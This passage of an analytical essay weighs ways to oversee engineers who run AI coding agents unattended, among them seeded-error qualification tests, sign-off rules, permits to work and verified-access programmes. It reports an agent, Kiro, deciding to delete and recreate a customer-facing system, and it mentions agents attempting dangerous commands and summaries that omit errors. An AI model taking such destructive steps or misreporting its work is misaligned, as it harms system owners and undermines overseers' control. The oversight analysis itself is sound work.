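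Japan has turned this kind of rating into a credential. After deaths and lawsuits in the early years of keyhole surgery, a professional society began testing surgeons in 2004. *The skill qualification system for portal hypertension in Japan* explains that candidates submit an unedited video of a whole operation, which examiners judge blind. The article cites a study in which certified surgeons' patients had fewer leaks where the bowel or stomach had been rejoined. *Evaluation of the advantage of surgeons certified by the endoscopic surgical skill* found fewer severe complications in rectal cancer operations when a certified surgeon took part. Five-year survival did not differ significantly (88.1% with a certified surgeon and 85.9% without).

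Neither result proves that the certificate improved anyone's surgery, because better surgeons may be more likely to apply for it. This hardly matters if the company uses a certificate only to decide who may turn on the mode, as long as the certificate identifies the more skilled people, but it does matter if the company hopes that requiring everyone to take the test will raise the general standard.

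### What licensing costs

Economists have long been suspicious of rules that let only qualified people do a job. In *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962), Milton Friedman argued that medical licensing allows doctors to limit their own numbers and so keep prices high. He preferred certification, which tells customers who is qualified without forbidding anyone else to work. A 2015 White House review of occupational licensing found that stricter rules were associated with better quality in only two of the 12 studies of quality it examined, and with higher prices in most studies of prices.

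The surgical evidence doesn't refute this, because it shows that skill matters, not that a ban would help. If Michigan had stopped the lowest-rated quarter of surgeons from operating and sent their patients to the highest-rated quarter, there would have been 93 fewer complications per 1,000 of these patients, at the rates Birkmeyer and colleagues found. But in the study by Varban and colleagues, the top-rated surgeons averaged 240 weight-loss operations a year and the bottom-rated 105, so the top group would have had to do about 44% more operations. If they couldn't, some patients would have waited or gone without surgery.

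A company pays for both the accidents and the lost work, so it has more reason than a profession to get the balance right, but the engineers who write its test may not share that incentive. If they already hold the permission, a difficult test protects their status and has no downside for them. It would help to have people who don't hold the permission set the pass mark, and to require the engineers who wrote the test to take a version they haven't seen.

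Germany's rules for driverless vehicles rely on a credential that is easy to check. Since 2021, the country's Road Traffic Act has required a technical supervisor, a person who can switch the vehicle off remotely and approve manoeuvres that it proposes when it can't continue by itself. The supervisor does not have to watch the vehicle constantly, so the job is rather like supervising an agent in auto mode. The original 2022 version of the accompanying regulation required a degree or a state-certified technician's qualification in a relevant branch of engineering. The manufacturer must also offer training on how the vehicle works and on the supervisor's duties.

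The training seems well chosen, but the degree is harder to justify. It may help someone understand why a sensor failed, but it is weak evidence that they will notice a bad manoeuvre in the fifth hour of a shift. It also excludes people such as experienced bus controllers, who might be very good at the job. The software equivalent would be requiring a computer science degree, which would be easy to check but would give the company almost no evidence of how well someone would handle the overnight run.

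### A test for agent supervisors

A better test for engineers would borrow aviation's order: knowledge first, then simulated failures, then supervised work.

The knowledge part should cover the system where the candidate wants to run agents, and that system's owner should grade it. The candidate gets a real job, such as updating some old code, and a list of everything their account can reach. They have to cut the list down to what the job needs, name the owner of each remaining item, flag any action that nobody could undo, and write the request to the agent. Then they have to restore a backup, because describing how is much easier than doing it. Some mistakes should fail a candidate outright, such as leaving the agent with the payroll password for a job that doesn't need it.

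The second part uses seeded errors. The examiner prepares the records of several overnight runs, with 80 changes in total, 20 of them wrong, and asks the candidate to find the errors. Some should be visible to any good programmer, such as a deleted test. Others, such as a valid command that cancels a colleague's job, should require knowledge of the system to spot. The agent's own summary should leave out a few of the errors. The company's log of blocked commands is a good source of examples because it records what agents have actually tried to do.

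Suppose the pass mark is 16 out of 20. If a candidate catches each error with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of passing is the sum of the chances of catching exactly 16, 17, 18, 19 and 20:

**P(pass) = Σ C(20, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)²⁰⁻ᵏ, for k = 16 to 20**

Here C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose which k errors the candidate catches. The table compares this test with a shorter and a longer one, all with a pass mark of 80%.

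| Share of errors the candidate usually catches | 10 errors, pass mark 8 | 20 errors, pass mark 16 | 40 errors, pass mark 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 93% pass | 96% pass | 98% pass |
| 80% | 68% pass | 63% pass | 59% pass |
| 60% | 17% pass | 5% pass | 1% pass |

A test with twenty errors to find separates good supervisors from mediocre ones quite well, and doubling its length adds little. No test of practical length can settle whether someone right at the pass mark is qualified. The calculation also treats the errors as unrelated. If ten of them are variations on one trick, a candidate who misses the trick fails because of a single gap in their knowledge.

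A pass means less when fewer of the candidates are good. If half the candidates catch 90% of errors and half catch 60%, about 95% of those who pass will be from the better group. If only one candidate in ten is in the better group, the figure drops to 68%. Retakes weaken the test further. A candidate who catches 60% of errors has a 5% chance of passing on a single attempt, but a 23% chance of passing at least once in five. One retake, with new errors, seems a reasonable limit.

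A candidate could also get full marks by rejecting every change, so the test needs a limit on wrong rejections. With 60 correct changes in the records, the examiner might allow nine. Someone who wrongly rejects 10% of good changes would stay within that limit 93% of the time, and someone who rejects 30% would do so less than 1% of the time. Even a candidate who catches 90% of errors and wrongly rejects 10% of good changes would pass both parts only about 89% of the time, which is another reason to allow a retake.

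The pass mark may be far too high for most engineers. When the AI was wrong, the very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating for 45.5% of mammograms. At that rate, they would pass a test like this about 0.2% of the time. If hardly any engineers pass, the company should not lower the mark just to get enough people to cover the work. Such a result would mean that reviewing agents' work in the morning does not protect the company, and that it should rely on narrower permissions instead.

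A pass also doesn't show that somebody is good enough to approve payroll commands by hand, where the break-even detection rate was 91%. To be 95% confident that a candidate meets that rate, the company would need to see them catch 32 seeded errors in a row.

The last part is a few supervised runs on real work, perhaps five, as the surgeons recommend. Five runs without an accident prove very little, because an engineer whose runs go wrong 10% of the time has a 59% chance of completing all five cleanly. The runs are useful because they let the supervisor see how the engineer words the request, what access they leave in place and how carefully they read the results. At least one run should be as long as the real job. In another, the supervisor should ask the engineer, without warning and wherever they happen to be, to stop the agent, since Summer Yue discovered only during her accident that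 she couldn't do it from her phone.

Candidates who fail need some way to improve. In *Young pediatric surgeons without endoscopic surgical skill qualification*, Ota, Tainaka and colleagues (2025) compared certified and uncertified surgeons operating on children in Japan and concluded that the uncertified ones could operate safely under expert supervision. Engineers who fail could likewise keep running agents while a qualified colleague checks the request and the results, and the company would lose less work than if it barred them.

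### Alertness during a test

People try harder in an exam, so a certificate may show how well an engineer can review an agent's work rather than how well they usually do. Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, even though they knew they were being evaluated. An engineer reading the fortieth routine report of the year has less reason to concentrate than those testers had.

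Errors are also far more common in the proposed exam, where a quarter of the changes are wrong, than in real work. In a laboratory experiment that Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues published in 2005, people searching cluttered images missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one in a hundred did. If only one change in a hundred were wrong in the exam, a candidate would need to review 2,000 changes to meet 20 errors, which would take nearly 17 hours at 30 seconds per change.

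It makes more sense to measure alertness during ordinary work. Airport security does this with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. A company could plant an error in an engineer's morning review once a fortnight, after telling everyone that this happens but not when. The error should exist only in the copy under review, so that missing it can't damage anything.

Each engineer would then face about 26 seeded errors a year, too few to judge individuals. But 20 engineers would together face about 520, enough to estimate the group's detection rate to within about four percentage points. If the group catches 85% of errors in the exam and 50% at work, harder exams won't help. The company would do better to give people fewer and more substantial things to review.

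### When the model changes

Pilots can rely on their equipment staying much the same. The FAA's 2018 criteria refer throughout to a companion document on approving the aircraft's landing systems, *Airworthiness Approval of Airborne Systems used for Takeoff, Precision Approach, Landing*, which the agency did not issue until 20 May 2026. Claude Code's auto mode, by contrast, went from a research preview to the default on every plan in the six months after March 2026, and Anthropic also changed the classifier. An engineer who qualified in March would have been supervising a noticeably different product by October.

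When the model changes, the engineer's knowledge of how the agent fails goes out of date, but their knowledge of the system does not. The payroll database is still on the same server, and the same colleague still owns it. The two parts of the certificate should therefore expire separately. The system part should lapse when the engineer changes teams or the system changes substantially, and the seeded-error part should lapse when the agent changes substantially.

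A company could scale the retest the way the FAA scales its demonstration rules, which require 25 to 100 landings depending on the airline's experience and how much of the aircraft or equipment is new. For a routine model update, the company might seed five errors, all based on mistakes the new model has made, and require the person to catch at least four. That is only a quick screen, because someone who catches 60% of errors would pass it 34% of the time. A switch to a different agent, or to a mode with fewer checks, would justify the full test.

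No one will know the new model's mistakes on the day of its release. Until the company has recorded some of them, it could limit the model to test systems, much as an airline lands in better weather for months before landing in the worst weather.

Frequent retesting also costs money. Suppose a company has 20 engineers who each run an agent on 250 nights a year, for 5,000 runs in total. The earlier assumptions about how often agents attempt dangerous actions and how many the classifier lets through still apply. In this example, five engineers fail the test, so their 1,250 runs don't happen, and each of those runs would have produced $20 of useful work. The engineers who pass learn enough to halve the damage from their own runs. The test takes four hours of each engineer's time, at $100 an hour.

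| Per year | Ordinary systems ($10,000 per dangerous action) | Payroll ($100,000 per dangerous action) |
|---|---|---|
| Harm avoided | $34,375 | $343,750 |
| Useful work lost | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| Cost of one test a year | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| **Net value** | **+$1,375** | **+$310,750** |

On ordinary systems, the qualification barely breaks even, and most of its cost is work that doesn't get done, as the economists would predict. Testing every three months would cost another $24,000 a year, which is more than the roughly $20,600 of harm left to prevent on those systems. On payroll systems, about $206,000 of harm remains, so quarterly tests would break even if they prevented about 12% of it.

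## Requiring sign-off from a senior colleague or the organisation

If an agent corrupts the payroll database, hundreds of colleagues could get their wages late. Passing a test does not give an engineer the right to take that risk for them, so somebody responsible for payroll has to agree to it. This is the best argument for sign-off. Companies also use sign-off to get a more experienced person to look for mistakes, but it is much less clear how well that works.

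### Seniority, competence and authority

Authority is the right to accept a risk on behalf of the people who would bear it. It differs from seniority and competence, and the three often belong to different people. At the engineer's company, the finance director has authority over payroll but can't read a shell command. The contractor who built the database understands the commands but has no right to put anyone's wages at risk. A principal engineer on the mobile app team outranks the contractor but knows little about the database and has no authority over it.

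Sign-off from the right person supplies authority, but it supplies competence only if the approver has the relevant skill, gets enough information and takes the time to use it. A rule that "a senior engineer must approve" guarantees only the approver's rank, so the principal engineer could satisfy it without understanding the job. For the overnight run, the rule should name the payroll system's owner, who can ask the contractor to check the technical details.

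A second signature can also make both people less careful, if each assumes the other has checked. One remedy is to keep the requester responsible after approval. The Pentagon does this in its rules for AI-assisted software, which took effect on 8 September 2026. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that a human must approve AI-generated changes to any function critical to security or safety, but developers "remain fully accountable" for the code.

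### Amazon's disputed rule

Amazon is the best-known case of a company requiring senior sign-off for AI-assisted work, though it may never have imposed that requirement. The case began in mid-December 2025, when engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud business, let the company's coding agent, Kiro, change a system that customers use. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment" and that the resulting interruption lasted 13 hours, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. The newspaper also reported that Kiro had the same permissions as the person running it, who had not needed the second person's approval that AWS would normally require.

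Amazon rejected this account in a public statement. It blamed "user error", specifically a misconfigured role, and argued that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one region, and Amazon received no customer inquiries about it. The company told the Financial Times that the engineer had broader permissions than expected. It also pointed out that Kiro asks for authorisation before acting unless the user changes that setting.

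The newspaper reported a second outage involving another Amazon coding assistant. A senior AWS employee described the outages as "small but entirely foreseeable". In its statement, Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false".

The two explanations for the December outage can both be true, since an agent can choose a destructive action and a mistake in the access settings can let it succeed. Amazon did not deny that Kiro was involved, only that its involvement mattered. Afterwards the company made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, which is a form of sign-off, although the reviewer doesn't have to be senior.

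The dispute over March 2026 is harder to resolve, because it concerns whether a rule existed at all. Amazon's online shop had suffered several outages, and its retail technology teams met on 10 March to discuss them. The Financial Times obtained a briefing for the meeting and an email from Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge. The briefing described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning that each affected many systems, and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. The newspaper reported, based on these documents, that junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer's sign-off for AI-assisted changes. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* presented the rule as already in force and covering all such changes.

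Amazon told Fortune that no such requirement exists. The company said that only one of the incidents under discussion was related to AI and that none involved AI-written code (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Proceed with caution’*). Tech Brew's *A vibe check for AI coding* reports that CNBC found the line about generative AI had disappeared from the briefing before the meeting.

Treadwell may have proposed a rule that Amazon never adopted, or Amazon may have adopted a narrower rule than the newspaper described. The public reports don't make clear what happened, and they contain no figures on outages before and after, so the case can't show whether senior sign-off works. A rule based on rank might not have covered the December outage, since none of these accounts gives the rank of the engineer who ran Kiro. Mandatory peer review would have applied whatever the engineer's rank.

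### Second checks in hospitals

Hospitals have much longer experience of asking a second person to check. Many require two nurses to check a high-risk medicine before a patient receives it. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2020) systematically reviewed 13 studies, of which only three were of good quality. One of the three linked double-checking to fewer errors, one found no link, and one measured only how often staff followed the rule. None of the 13 measured whether patients suffered less harm. Across the studies, staff carried out the second check for between 52% and 97% of doses.

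This is weak evidence that double-checking works, but it isn't good evidence that double-checking fails. Part of the difficulty is that "double-checking" can mean two things. In an independent check, the second nurse works out the dose without knowing the first nurse's answer. In a primed check, the first nurse asks something like "This is five millilitres, isn't it?", and the second nurse looks and agrees. Only three of the studies reported whether and how they distinguished the two.

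Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2021) did separate them in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*. Observers watched nurses at an Australian children's hospital give 5,140 doses, of which hospital policy required a double-check for 3,563. Nurses did a primed check for 3,296 of these and an independent one for 36. Where policy required the check, doses that got one were not clearly safer than doses that didn't (odds ratio 0.89, interval 0.65 to 1.21). Where the check was optional, the odds of an error were 29% lower for doses that nurses chose to check (interval 5% to 46%).

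Nurses may check more carefully when they have their own reason to, or the nurses who choose to check may be more careful in general. Either way, requiring everyone to get a second signature may not produce the benefit seen with voluntary checks. The study included too few independent checks to learn much about them.

Sign-off for agents will usually be primed unless the company designs it otherwise. The engineer forwards the agent's summary with a note that it looks fine, and the senior colleague reads the summary and agrees. To make the check independent, the reviewer could first read only the original request, list the files and tables the run should have changed, and then compare that list with the log of actual changes. An unrequested edit to the backup schedule would stand out. This takes longer than reading a summary, and even the nurses' mostly primed checks averaged 6.4 minutes each.

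### How much senior time a rule would use

Suppose a team has ten engineers who each make twelve changes a day with agents, and a careful review takes ten minutes:

**10 engineers × 12 changes × 10 minutes = 1,200 minutes, or 20 hours a day**

Reviewing 120 changes a day at ten minutes each would occupy two and a half senior engineers full time. A senior engineer with other duties might manage two hours of careful review a day, so the company would need ten of them, one for every engineer under review. If it has only two, they can either review 24 changes a day properly while the queue grows by 96, or keep up by spending two minutes on each change.

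Most companies would probably drift towards two minutes, because a growing queue is easier to notice than a shallow review. Seniority wouldn't protect reviewers from the approval fatigue that Anthropic's 1,053 testers showed. The problem also gets worse as agents improve, because if the engineers' output doubles, so does the review time. Tech Brew reports that companies can already generate far more software than they can easily review.

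The cost of review is hard to justify on ordinary systems, even if the company can find the time. At $100 an hour, a ten-minute review costs about $17. Under the earlier assumptions, the average session in auto mode causes $11 of harm. If each session produces one change, even a reviewer who caught every problem would cost more than they saved.

The average on the payroll system is $110, and the review pays for itself there if the reviewer catches more than about 15% of what the classifier missed. Anthropic's testers caught about 5%. A reviewer who knows the payroll system may well do better, but a senior job title alone may not be enough.

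Even these figures flatter the review of finished changes, which can only prevent harm that waits until the code goes live.

A company can reduce the burden by requiring senior sign-off only for critical changes, as the Pentagon does with its approval rule for critical functions. If one change in ten qualifies, the 20 hours fall to two. But engineers who want to finish their work have a reason to describe a change as routine. Defining critical changes by what they touch, such as the payroll folder, is safer than asking engineers how risky their own work is.

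### Permits for dangerous work

Heavy industry mostly avoids this problem by approving whole jobs. A permit to work is a written agreement between the people responsible for a plant and those about to do dangerous work there. *Why are permit to work systems important?*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), gives the examples of welding, entering a vessel and cutting into pipes that carry hazardous substances. Permits also help coordinate jobs that could conflict.

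HSE's detailed guidance booklet, HSG250, describes a permit process that involves several signatures. The table lists the main steps, with a possible equivalent for the overnight run.

| Step | At a plant | For an overnight run |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The work team identifies the job, the exact equipment and the limits of the work | The engineer names the database, the permitted actions and the finishing time |
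| Precautions | The permit lists the hazards and what to isolate, such as a valve to lock shut | The engineer lists everything the agent could reach and the passwords it must not have |
| Issue | Someone responsible for the plant confirms that the precautions are in place and signs for a fixed period | The payroll owner has someone test that the agent's account is as limited as the request claims, then signs for one night |
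| Acceptance | The person in charge of the work signs to confirm that they understand the hazards, and briefs the workers | The engineer signs and briefs whoever is on call |
| Handover | If the work outlasts a shift, the next person in charge learns its state and signs | The on-call colleague takes over responsibility for stopping the run |
| Hand-back | The work team signs that the job is finished, and the issuer takes the plant back and cancels the permit | The engineer reports what changed, the owner checks it, and the company withdraws the agent's access |

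The important difference from ordinary sign-off, shown in the third row, is that the person issuing the permit has to confirm that someone has physically shut the valve, not just judge whether the plan sounds sensible. The person with the authority to approve the work therefore doesn't have to be the one with the technical competence. For example, a payroll owner who can't read code could still ask for proof that the agent's account fails when it tries to open the salary table.

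HSE emphasises that issuing a permit does not by itself make a job safe. It also warns against using permits for every activity, because that weakens the whole system. Engineers who need permits for trivial changes, such as fixing a spelling mistake, will soon stop reading them.

### How the permits failed at Piper Alpha

Piper Alpha was an oil and gas platform in the North Sea. On 6 July 1988, one of its two pumps for condensate, a liquid that forms from natural gas, was out of service. Contractors had removed the pump's safety valve for testing. They couldn't refit it before the evening, so they left a metal plate over the open pipe and suspended their permit until the next day. A separate permit covered maintenance on the same pump, but that work had not yet begun.

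At about 9.45 p.m. the other pump stopped and would not restart. The night shift knew about the maintenance permit, but since nobody had started that work, they prepared to bring the first pump back into use. They did not know that its safety valve was missing. Nobody had mentioned it at the shift handover, the suspended permit was in the safety office instead of the control room, and the two permits for the pump did not refer to each other. Lord Cullen's public inquiry concluded that condensate most probably escaped around the plate when the night shift restarted the pump. The condensate exploded at about 10 p.m., and the disaster killed 167 people.

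The inquiry found that staff had routinely departed from the written permit procedure and that the operating company's monitoring had not detected this. HSE's *Permit to Work Systems* lists poor handovers and insufficient monitoring among the common failures, along with wrong information on the permit and unauthorised staff carrying out permit duties.

A company could easily repeat the mistake with an agent. Suppose the payroll owner approves an overnight run that moves salary records into a new format. During the run, the payroll service goes down, and an on-call engineer restarts it without knowing that the agent is working. The service begins writing to records that the agent has only half moved. The owner's approval was valid, but it was in an email the engineer had never seen. Approvals should therefore appear where on-call staff look before touching a system, grouped by system so that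 two jobs on one database show up together.

Authority also mattered after the explosion. Managers on two connected platforms kept oil flowing while Piper Alpha burned, and the inquiry criticised the delay in shutting down. A company that requires sign-off to start an agent should let anyone on call stop it without asking permission.

### Approving a weapon before anyone uses it

The US military requires sign-off at a higher level, and for a type of weapon rather than a single job. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, sets this rule for weapons that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development begins: the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint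 Chiefs of Staff. A second review takes place before the military puts the weapon into use, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the one for research and engineering.

In the earlier review, the officials check the design and the plans. The weapon must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". It must also finish its task within the time and area they intend, or stop or ask for more input. In the later review, the officials look for results from tests under realistic conditions, a way to monitor changes in how and where the military uses the weapon, and proof that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it doesn't work as intended. Each review also requires a legal assessment.

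Under the directive, the three officials have the authority to accept the risk, but they don't have to supply all the expertise. A working group of specialists supports them, and the military services must certify that operators have had training. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) also notes that the controls must be readily understandable to trained operators. A company could divide the work in the same way, by having executives approve an agent and mode for a particular system and using a separate test to decide who may run it.

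The weapon needs both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, targets or surroundings change beyond what the officials approved. For agents, a new model or access to a new database would be a reasonable trigger for another review.

The exemptions are broad, however. Weapons that engage only targets an operator has selected don't need the review. Supervised systems that defend bases or crewed ships against sudden attacks are also exempt, as long as they target equipment and not people. The directive excludes autonomous cyber capabilities altogether, so a military hacking agent would not need this approval. The deputy secretary can also waive the review if there is an urgent military need. Congress has since legislated on the notification of such waivers, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

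It is hard to know whether the process has made any weapon safer. In March 2019, more than six years after the original directive, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. Officials have since declined to discuss particular systems, though one said in 2023 that the process had started (DefenseScoop, *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*, 2023). Perhaps the exemptions covered everything the military wanted, or project managers avoided designs that would have needed a review. The advocates and experts interviewed by Breaking Defense (2023) welcomed the 2023 revision because it turned a vague process into a procedure that people could follow. If the vagueness had been putting managers off, the old rule may have prevented good projects as well as bad ones.

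The rule may soon change. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline passed on 3 September, but the January 2023 version still appears to be the latest one public. A week after the memorandum, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to the defence secretary about the danger of a rapid update and asked what would reduce the risks if it shortened testing or limited commanders' judgment. A Senate committee has backed a bill that would write the review process into law and create a record of failures and near misses.

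That bill also tries to define "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase that has lacked a clear definition, as Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) explains. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that needs no further intervention after activation, and it allows the military to build and use such weapons with approval. Yet a defence official told NOTUS for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that under the directive a human operator has always been "in the loop". A company rule that requires "appropriate human oversight" of agents would invite the same confusion, because one manager would think it forbade the overnight run and another would think it was enough to read the results the next morning.

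### What European law and Singapore's guidance require

The EU's AI Act does not require the people who oversee high-risk AI systems to be senior. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can understand their limits, override their output and stop them, and to help overseers stay aware of automation bias. Article 26(2) requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority", and to give them the support they need. This standard would rule out both a senior manager who doesn't understand the system and a skilled technician who isn't allowed to switch it off.

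The Act requires a double-check for one especially sensitive use, identifying people remotely from their face or another physical trait. Article 14(5) generally forbids acting on a match until at least two competent people have verified it separately. The word "separately" suggests an independent check, unlike the primed checks that most of the Australian nurses did. Lawmakers can make exceptions for policing, migration and border control.

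The EU has postponed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, such as medical devices. Using an agent to rank job applicants would count as high-risk, but using a coding agent to update payroll software probably wouldn't. The Act therefore doesn't require anyone to appoint a supervisor for most overnight runs, though it describes the role well.

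Singapore's 2026 framework for agents is voluntary and more specific about when to ask for approval. It recommends that organisations require approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data or making a payment, and for behaviour that is unusual for the agent. Requests should be short and clear enough for the approver to understand. The framework also recommends training approvers to recognise common failures and auditing whether their oversight works. Auditing is the easiest of these to neglect, because an approval log looks the same whether or not anyone read the requests. Adding requests with deliberate errors to the queue would show whether approvers are reading them.

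### Approval per action, per project or per period

How often to require sign-off depends on what the approver can realistically judge. The table is based on the same ten engineers, assuming that each starts a new project every ten working days, that each project takes an hour to approve, and that each person's permission is renewed every three months, which takes two hours. The figure for single actions is the one given earlier for reviewing every change. Approving every command would take far longer.

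| Sign-off for | What the approver can judge | Senior time per day | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each action or change | The exact command or code | 20 hours | Reviewers fall behind or stop reading |
| Each project | The goal, the agent's access and the worst likely outcome | 1 hour | The work can drift beyond what the approver agreed to |
| Each period | The engineer's record and the systems they may use | About 20 minutes | Nobody considers any particular job |

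Periodic sign-off suits ordinary systems, where the main worry is whether someone can still be trusted with an agent. In effect, it renews the person's qualification, and a named person accepts responsibility for the decision. It would have helped little at Amazon in December if the engineer had a good record and nobody had noticed the excess permissions.

Sign-off per project is the closest to a permit to work and seems the best default for live systems. The approver makes one substantial decision, which people seem to take more seriously than a stream of small ones. But a project can last for weeks, and an agent that began by updating old code may end up changing the database. The approval should therefore list the systems it covers and expire on a fixed date, preferably with software enforcing both limits.

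Requiring sign-off for each action makes sense for the few actions that nobody can undo. If two of the team's 120 daily changes are irreversible, reviewing them takes 20 minutes a day. With project approvals and renewals every three months included, sign-off would take the senior engineers about an hour and 40 minutes a day, roughly a twelfth of the time needed to review every change.

Overnight runs complicate this, because the payroll owner is asleep when the agent reaches the irreversible step. An owner woken at two in the morning would probably not answer carefully. It would be better to set up the job so that the agent prepares the new salary records alongside the old ones and stops there. The owner can then compare the totals in the morning and decide whether to delete the originals.

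## Access decided by AI developers and governments

AI developers reserve their models' help with hacking, and with some kinds of biology, for customers whose identity and purpose they have checked. This is called verified access, and since June 2026 the US government has had a say in who gets it. Suppose the payroll owner agrees to a different overnight job, in which an agent attacks a copy of the payroll system to find its weaknesses before a criminal does. The agent may refuse if the customer lacks verified access, even though the engineer is qualified and the owner has signed.

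### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI launched its programme on 5 February 2026 alongside a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of the request "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from someone who wants to fix the flaws or someone who wants to exploit them. If the model's response depends only on the request, it can't help defenders without also helping attackers. Checking who is asking gives the developer information that the request doesn't contain.

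In April, OpenAI added more levels of access and a more permissive model for the highest level. It planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*. It introduced the current tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, in August (Ticong, 2026, *OpenAI Gives Approved Security Providers Access to Advanced Daybreak Cyber Models*). With Blue, some general models refuse less often for defensive work, such as analysing malware. Red adds specialised cyber models and covers penetration testing (trying to break into a system with its owner's permission). Users with neither tier can still get ordinary help with reviewing and patching code.

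Individuals can apply only for Blue. OpenAI requires them to be at least 18, to have an eligible paid plan and to turn on a security setting that disables passwords. They also need a FIDO2 security key, a small physical device containing a secret that nobody can copy off it, so a stolen password is not enough to get into the account. They must meet these requirements before starting the identity check, which includes a government ID and signals such as the health of the applicant's device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. The July article reported that existing members had until 1 September to meet the new security requirements, but OpenAI's help pages now give the deadline as 1 October 2026.

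Organisations follow a separate route, set out in OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*. A verification company, Persona, checks that the business is real, and OpenAI then decides which tier it qualifies for, if any. After approval, the extra help stays off until an account owner turns it on for particular users or projects. Red also requires single sign-on, and the newest cyber model, GPT-6 Cyber, needs another approval.

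When deciding whether to approve an applicant, OpenAI considers the applicant's identity, the intended use, the risk, and how much the applicant could do for cybersecurity more widely. Completing every step, signing a contract or making a purchase doesn't guarantee approval. OpenAI says in *Request Daybreak Access* that it doesn't expect these checks to prevent all misuse, so it keeps some safeguards on for approved users as well.

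### Anthropic's Mythos models

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, to roughly 50 partners through Project Glasswing. That month, an OpenAI researcher told reporters that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity, according to Axios. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 2 June that about 150 more organisations would join. By then, the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws.

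The two companies' programmes now look quite similar. In October, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* expanded from one level of access to three.

| Tier | Who can apply | Main uses |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, incident response, checking patches |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Penetration testing, writing code that exploits a flaw |
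| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming flaws |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Penetration testing, writing code that exploits a flaw |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Testing critical systems such as power grids |

Anthropic asks for more evidence at the higher tiers. A company's own team of testers must describe its members, prove that the company has a security programme, and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. The team also needs one proof of competence, which can be professional certificates, published work or a redacted report of an earlier test. The terms for Defense Access are lighter but will tighten on 15 December 2026, when Anthropic will stop allowing long-lived API keys, the passwords that programs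 use to reach the model.

A customer can also benefit from a restricted model without being able to direct it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the riskiest behaviour occurs when users have direct access, because a malicious user can steer the model towards an attack. The company's Claude Security product therefore runs Mythos on the customer's code and returns only a list of flaws with suggested patches, and a person must approve each patch. The engineer could use this to check the payroll software's code, but it would not replace an attack on the running system.

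### Verified access in biology

Biology programmes rely more on institutions. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes a family of biology models with two tiers, Discovery for everyday work and Research for more advanced projects. Organisations apply through an authorised representative, while a lab at an American university can apply through its principal investigator. A university email address is not enough to qualify, and one lab's approval doesn't cover other labs.

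OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires biologists who want fewer restrictions on the company's general models to have a research purpose that fits their institution's mission. It also requires controls against insider threats, including a named person who oversees access, and a report to OpenAI within 24 hours of any suspected misuse. These conditions make the institution watch its own staff, which OpenAI can't easily do from outside.

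Anthropic was slower to open its strongest models to biologists. In August 2026, its generally available Fable models still blocked professional biology questions. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* said biologists would have to use the less capable Opus models while the company set up a programme with the US government. Life scientists can now apply for Mythos 5.2.

### What the model will help with and how long it works alone

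Verified access mostly restricts which subjects a model will help with and hardly affects how independently it runs. For example, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* states that the company's two leading models, Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, are the same underlying model with different safeguards. An engineer can leave Fable updating payroll code all night without joining any access programme, but would need verified access to have Mythos attack a copy of the same payroll system, even if they approved every command.

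| | Engineer approves each action | Agent runs alone overnight |
|---|---|---|
| Updating payroll code | No verification | No verification |
| Attacking a copy of the payroll system | Verification | The same verification |

OpenAI's programme works the same way. Its Daybreak troubleshooting page gives the command for using the extra capabilities in a scripted run and lists no further approval requirement.

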